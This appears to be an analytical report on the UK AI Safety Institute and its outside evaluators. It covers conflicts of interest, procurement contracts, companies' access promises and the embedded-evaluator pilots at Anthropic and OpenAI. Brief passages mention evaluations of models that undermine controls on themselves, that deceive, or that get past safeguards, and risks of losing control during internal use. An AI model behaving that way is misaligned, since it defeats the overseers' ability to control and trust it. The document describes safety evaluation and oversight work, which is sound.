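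The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), replied that the government had brought expertise in "without compromising our impartiality", and that AISI was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. The government added that people joining AISI's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest. Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs* reported that Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, answered that protection against capture had to "go beyond declaring interests". She was right, because a declaration can reveal a financial interest such as shares in a company, but people are not asked to declare that they agree with their colleagues about which risks matter. Donelan's point that AISI does not regulate is a fair answer for AISI, but it would not apply to the regulator that Apollo proposed.

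Other critics were more concerned that companies could refuse testing than about who carried it out. In *Under the radar* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, noted that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, while Britain and the United States relied on voluntary commitments from companies. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute wanted regulators to have powers to scrutinise models and perhaps block unsafe releases.

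The government replied that it would not legislate until it understood the risks and the possible remedies. That is a reason to test, but under a voluntary system the companies also influence how quickly the evidence arrives. The criticism was about AISI's powers and is compatible with respect for its work. The Ada Lovelace Institute later called that work "world-leading", according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

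Heidy Khlaaf, who had led Trail of Bits' work with the Taskforce, later took a stricter view of independence. When AISI changed its name in 2025, Khlaaf called for safety-critical evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships" in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. Khlaaf was writing about military uses of frontier AI and did not discuss the 2023 contracts, but this standard would rule out much of the Taskforce's work, which relied on developers' cooperation for access.

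### How neutral was the "neutral third party"?

Hogarth's phrase fits the Taskforce in one sense, because it did not build or sell the models. Whether the phrase fits the people and organisations around the Taskforce depends on the case.

Paul Christiano is the hardest case. He ran a research team at OpenAI until he left in 2021, and he co-founded ARC, the parent of ARC Evals. Hogarth announced Christiano's seat on the advisory board and the partnership with ARC Evals in the same report, without mentioning whether Christiano had helped choose the partner. DSIT did not respond when The Citizens asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. No public contract with ARC Evals has been found, so there is no evidence that he or ARC made money from the arrangement. But a government partnership is valuable to a young non-profit even without a fee, and a short statement that he had stayed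 out of the decision would have addressed most of the concern.

ARC Evals' earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic was the best reason to choose it, but it also gave the evaluator relationships to protect. Its successor, METR, now has a conflict-of-interest policy and counts AISI among its funders. Under its current rules, which may differ from those of 2023, METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept model access and large amounts of free use from the companies. An evaluator that refuses developers' money can therefore still need their permission to test their models.

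Gryphon Scientific worked for Anthropic and for the British government in the same year. A firm in that position might soften the findings it gives the government to keep a commercial client. Casagrande's blunt statement to the Senate forum suggests that the commercial work had not silenced Gryphon, but other firms would still have an incentive to hold back.

Hogarth also had conflicts of interest. He had invested in more than 50 AI companies, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth*. In June, the UK government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Hogarth told the Lords that he had reviewed every investment with the department's most senior civil servant, and that the job was unpaid and selling had been expensive for him.

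That official, Sarah Munby (2023), wrote to the committee on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, which she would not publish because it was commercially sensitive. She added that the department was still putting measures in place, four months after Hogarth's appointment. The House of Lords committee found no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and later policy. But it criticised the lack of a deadline and of public detail, and recommended that people in such posts confirm within six months that the measures are complete.

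Everyone else was covered by DSIT's ordinary rules, which Munby described as applying to all appointments. Appointees had to follow the department's conflicts policy and, on leaving, the business appointment rules, which govern the jobs people may take after government service. Neither Munby nor Hogarth described any rule requiring partner organisations to disclose their work for AI developers, although individual contracts may have included one. This left a gap in what the public could check, because much of the expertise came from organisations rather than appointees.

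### Where the views part

The Taskforce relied on leading companies' promises to the Prime Minister that they would give its researchers deep access to their models, and Hogarth treated this as enough to begin. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that government negotiate access for outside evaluators or require companies to grant it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal goes furthest, since a regulator that could block a release would have leverage to obtain access. A tester without that power has to consider, whenever it publishes unwelcome findings, whether the company will give it access again.

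Hogarth wanted testing skill to stay inside government, which is why recruitment came first. Under a grant system, it would stay with the evaluators, where other governments and companies could also use it. Under a contract, officials who work alongside the firm may learn enough to repeat the test, but if they only receive a report, the skill leaves with the firm. Lawrence told the Lords that a central group of experts takes in new knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of the organisation. Skill kept inside government may therefore still not reach the departments that need it.

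**What makes a tester independent.** Hogarth considered a tester independent if it was not the developer. Thurnherr and colleagues look at who pays, The Citizens looked at personal ties and shared beliefs, and Khlaaf wants complete separation from industry. Few organisations in 2023 could have met all these standards and still known how to examine a frontier model. Publication can partly make up for a lack of independence, because others can then check a tester's work whatever its connections. The AI Safety Institute called itself "an independent evaluator" but kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from using them to manipulate the results. That is a sensible precaution for some tests, but it means outsiders must take the institute's independence partly on trust.

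## What happened after 2023: access, skills and independence

### What the companies promised

In June 2023, Rishi Sunak told London Tech Week that the AI laboratories had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, the New Statesman reported. The wording was loose enough that a company could keep the promise by handing over a model months before release, or by giving the Taskforce generous use of a product already on sale.

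Accounts of what companies agreed to at Bletchley that November differ slightly. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) wrote that nine leading companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. Four days later, the AI Safety Institute wrote that countries and companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating" on such tests, and that the leading companies had agreed to work with governments on them, but it did not specify when the tests would take place. The companies do not appear to have publicly promised to hand over every new model, so it is hard to say which companies, if any, broke a commitment.

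By February 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing AISI to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a short item on a Financial Times report from that month. AISI already had access to Google's unreleased Gemini Ultra, but no policy stopped a company from releasing a model that testers had found risky.

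In May 2024, the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* mentioned one frontier model that AISI had tested before release and described "real engagement" from the leading companies. But according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a House of Commons committee reported that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, and it wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused. Both accounts can be true if some companies cooperated and others did not.

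Access then improved. In November 2024, *Our First Year*, by AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, reported that AISI had evaluated 16 models and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies working with it. It did not say how many of the models AISI had tested before release, but the number was probably fewer than 16 because AISI also tested models already on sale.

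Companies could still decide, model by model, whether to give AISI access before release. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. TIME reported that August that Google DeepMind had not given AISI the model before release, although the company said it had shared the model with the institute. Withholding the model until release might be consistent with a generous reading of the June 2023 promise, but not with the Bletchley agreement as Hogarth described it.

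### Why AISI would not certify a model

In October 2024, the AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said the science of evaluation was "too nascent" for independent tests to work as certification, so more access would not have let the institute declare a model safe.

The main difficulty is that testers cannot be sure they have seen the most a model can do. Someone else may get better results by wording requests differently, training the model further or connecting it to other software. AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get close to what a motivated attacker would achieve.

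Time was a further constraint. AISI was piloting three levels of testing. The lightest relied on automated tests and took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. The second added manual work and some expert probing, and the tests alone took another one to two weeks. The deepest could include studies with human participants and took several weeks. AISI planned to move up a level only when the level below produced worrying results, but it did not yet know how often the quick tests would miss something that the slower ones would catch.

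AISI also thought it would be better to test models at intervals throughout their development and use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) made a similar case two years later. Apollo wrote that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for some time, and some of the most serious risks of losing control arise during internal use. As an example, Apollo cited a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident arose much earlier in development than any final test.

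### Whether outside partners shared the access

There is little sign that AISI passed its early access on to its partners. Hogarth described the partners as helping the in-house team build tests, and most of the 2024 contracts are for similar work. None of the contract notices mentions unreleased models. AISI may have shared access under confidential terms, but evaluators who wanted early access generally had to ask developers for it directly.

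A member of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, described this problem in a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post. SecureBio wanted to test models for biological risks before release, but without a government mandate it was up to each laboratory to agree. (The defence think tank RUSI has a "Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce", which is a different body from the government's.)

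### More staff and more suppliers

AISI had 23 technical researchers by February 2024, and Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It passed 30 in May. Its new research directors were Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford. The researchers' combined experience, Hogarth's preferred measure, grew more slowly, from 150 years in November 2023 to 168 in January 2024. Two senior people had stepped back by then. David Krueger returned to academia, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October 2023, was to work with AISI in another way.

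The number of partners doubled from 11 to 22 by February 2024, which suggests that the new staff were not replacing them. Spending rose too. Contracts Finder (2024) lists six direct awards that ran in the first months of the year, and Find Tender's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’) to use in the evaluation of AI* (2024) records a seventh. Together they were worth £2.51 million, nearly twice the 2023 total.

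| Supplier | Dates in 2024 | Value | Work | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 11 January to 11 April | £1,054,475 | Bypassing safeguards, models that handle several media, obscuring biological data, targeted phishing | Contracts Finder |
| Gryphon Scientific | 15 January to 8 April | £392,487 | Analysis and research for AISI's safety programmes | Contracts Finder |
| Pattern Labs | 1 February to 25 April | £293,151 | Cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis, advice | Contracts Finder |
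| Trail of Bits | 1 January to 1 April | £255,600 | Evaluation of safeguards | Contracts Finder |
| FutureHouse | 5 February to 1 April | £235,084 | Biology evaluations for models with tools | Contracts Finder |
| Rethink Priorities | Signed 15 February | £155,012 | Sets of evaluation tasks | Find a Tender |
| Gray Swan | 29 January to 25 March | £128,770 | Safeguards and offensive cyber abilities | Contracts Finder |

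About two-thirds of the money went to three of the original partners. Faculty's contract was more than twice as large as in 2023, and Gryphon's was more than seven times as large. Trail of Bits received less than half of its 2023 amount.

The official reasons for skipping competition are no more convincing than they were the year before. Find Tender's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024) gives the familiar explanation that only Trail of Bits could supply the service, "owing to technical reasons". Yet Faculty, Pattern Labs and Gray Swan all had contracts for work on safeguards in the same months. Their tasks may have differed in ways the one-line descriptions don't show, but the department could plainly find several firms that understood the subject.

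### From direct awards to competition

From mid-2024, the department bought more of its outside work through a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers that stays open to new ones. Contracts Finder uses that label for both small competitions and direct purchases, so a contract with the label may have been awarded without competition.

Two notices do record competition. Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists four tenders for a set of automated chemistry and biology tests. Deloitte won the contract. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists 18 tenders, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. Quality counted for 70% of the score in that contest, price for 20% and social value for 10%. Rethink Priorities won the contract, worth £2.5 million at first and up to £5 million in all. The department filed both purchases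 under the heading for awards without a prior call for competition, so a simple search for uncompetitive contracts would wrongly include them.

| Awarded | Supplier | Value | Work | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Deloitte | £400,000 | Chemistry and biology tests | Find a Tender |
| September 2024 | Pattern Labs | £459,000 | Design of cyber evaluations | Contracts Finder |
| September 2024 | Pattern Labs | £459,875 | Research with AISI's safeguards analysts | Contracts Finder |
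| October 2024 | Faculty | £298,630 | Mapping how attackers could get past safeguards | Contracts Finder |
| October 2024 | Smarter Society | £2,300,000 | Running a fund for outside evaluations | Contracts Finder |
| December 2024 | Capgemini | £1,875,000 | Help with contracting evaluation partners | Contracts Finder |
| December 2024 | Frontier Economics | £3,000,000 | Research on call until January 2027 | Contracts Finder |
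| July 2025 | Rethink Priorities | Up to £5,000,000 | Cyber and autonomy evaluations, research | Find a Tender |
| December 2025 | RAND Europe | £348,959 | AI risks in critical infrastructure | Contracts Finder |

The two Rethink Priorities contracts offer the most informative comparison. In February 2024, the department wrote that only Rethink Priorities could supply sets of evaluation tasks. Seventeen months later, 18 organisations bid for a larger contract of a similar kind. The market had surely grown, and the second contract covered more, but the number of bidders makes it harder to believe that Rethink Priorities was the only possible supplier in 2024.

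So contracting grew alongside the in-house team. When AISI set up the £2.3 million fund, it said it wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". The outsiders' job also changed. In 2023, Trail of Bits had assessed models against its own breakdown of a cyber-attack. By late 2024, much of the outside work was building tests for AISI to use, and one of the Pattern Labs teams met an AISI researcher every week. That arrangement gives officials a better chance of learning the method than a finished report would.

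Even as it grew, AISI paid Capgemini, a large consultancy, £1.9 million for just over three months of work that included finding and contracting evaluators. This suggests AISI had more technical staff than people who could run purchases quickly. Disclosure was also sometimes late. The notice for the evaluation fund appeared in October 2025, almost a year after the award and six months after the contract had ended.

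In January 2025, AISI was considering a three-year agreement with several firms, at an estimated value of £19.5 million. The *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), an early notice on Find Tender, invited suppliers to discuss the agreement but did not commit the department to anything. RAND Europe's contract, which ran from January to July 2026, was for ways to identify and monitor risks in sectors such as energy and did not involve testing models.

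### New owners for two partners

Two of the four firms that held Taskforce contracts now belong to much larger consultancies. Deloitte (2024) announced on 29 April 2024 that it had bought "substantially all of the assets" of Gryphon Scientific, three weeks after Gryphon's AISI contract ended. Gryphon's specialists joined Deloitte's American consulting arm. Deloitte's British firm won the chemistry and biology contract in July 2024, though the notice does not show whether former Gryphon staff worked on it.

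Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty on 16 March 2026 for an undisclosed price (Accenture, 2026). More than 400 people moved from Faculty to Accenture, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, became Accenture's chief technology officer.

Neither purchase proves that the testers became less independent. Before the purchases, Faculty already had many commercial clients and Gryphon had worked for Anthropic. But Accenture makes money by helping companies adopt AI, so it has a general interest in customers finding AI models safe enough to use. In October 2026, Anthropic also named Accenture as one of the evaluators of Anthropic's models, which was a new role for Accenture.

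### Evaluators inside the companies

METR and Apollo Research instead developed much closer ties with the developers. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. The access they described was much broader than what Sunak had announced in 2023, because it covered the training process and the companies' safety practices as well as finished models.

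Anthropic went first, in October, when it gave six METR staff laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Anthropic gives the other evaluators of its models, including SecureBio and Accenture, less access and narrower rights to publish.

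In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR and two younger organisations that study how models work and behave, Transluce and Goodfire. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

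The pilot offers less than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had pledged. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the four partners credible and the investigations valuable, but saw the announcement as a retreat from the pledge. A project of six weeks or four months can examine a set question, but it cannot follow a company's conduct over years, as a resident bank examiner does.

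The comparison with banks has a bigger weakness, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that many METR employees would fail to meet the independence rules for accountants.

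The point about authority is hard to answer. The social ties matter less if METR uses its freedom to publish. Anthropic has given up any veto and lets METR dispute redactions in public, so it would struggle to suppress a critical finding. But METR could still soften a report's wording out of friendship with the people under review, and the terms don't address that.

Money is less of a problem for METR than it was for the small evaluators of 2023. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, far more than all the AISI contracts listed above combined. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's funding helps it meet the financial requirement, but the operational one is harder to meet because its team needs Anthropic's equipment, premises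 and goodwill to see anything.

### Was the Taskforce a template?

Other governments copied parts of what Britain built. Ilott and Leung counted ten newer bodies equivalent to AISI by November 2024, and reported that other governments were using Inspect, AISI's free testing software. The UK's 2024 agreement with the United States, *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, commits the two countries' institutes to a shared approach to evaluations, including methods and infrastructure, and to at least one joint test. Canada agreed its own partnership with the UK that May.

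These are signs that the in-house institute and its tools spread, but they are weak evidence that the partnerships with outside evaluators did too. Neither the American institute nor the EU's AI Office appears to have cited the eleven partnerships as a model in any public document. The AI Office has put evaluation work out to tender, but it may not have been following the Taskforce, since any public body short of specialists is likely to hire some. Unlike the Taskforce, the AI Office also has a law behind it, the EU's AI Act.

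The American plan of late 2026 differs more clearly from the Taskforce's approach. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Like the Taskforce, the accord relies on outside experts and voluntary cooperation. But the Taskforce's contractors worked for the government, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and agreed the terms of access with them directly.
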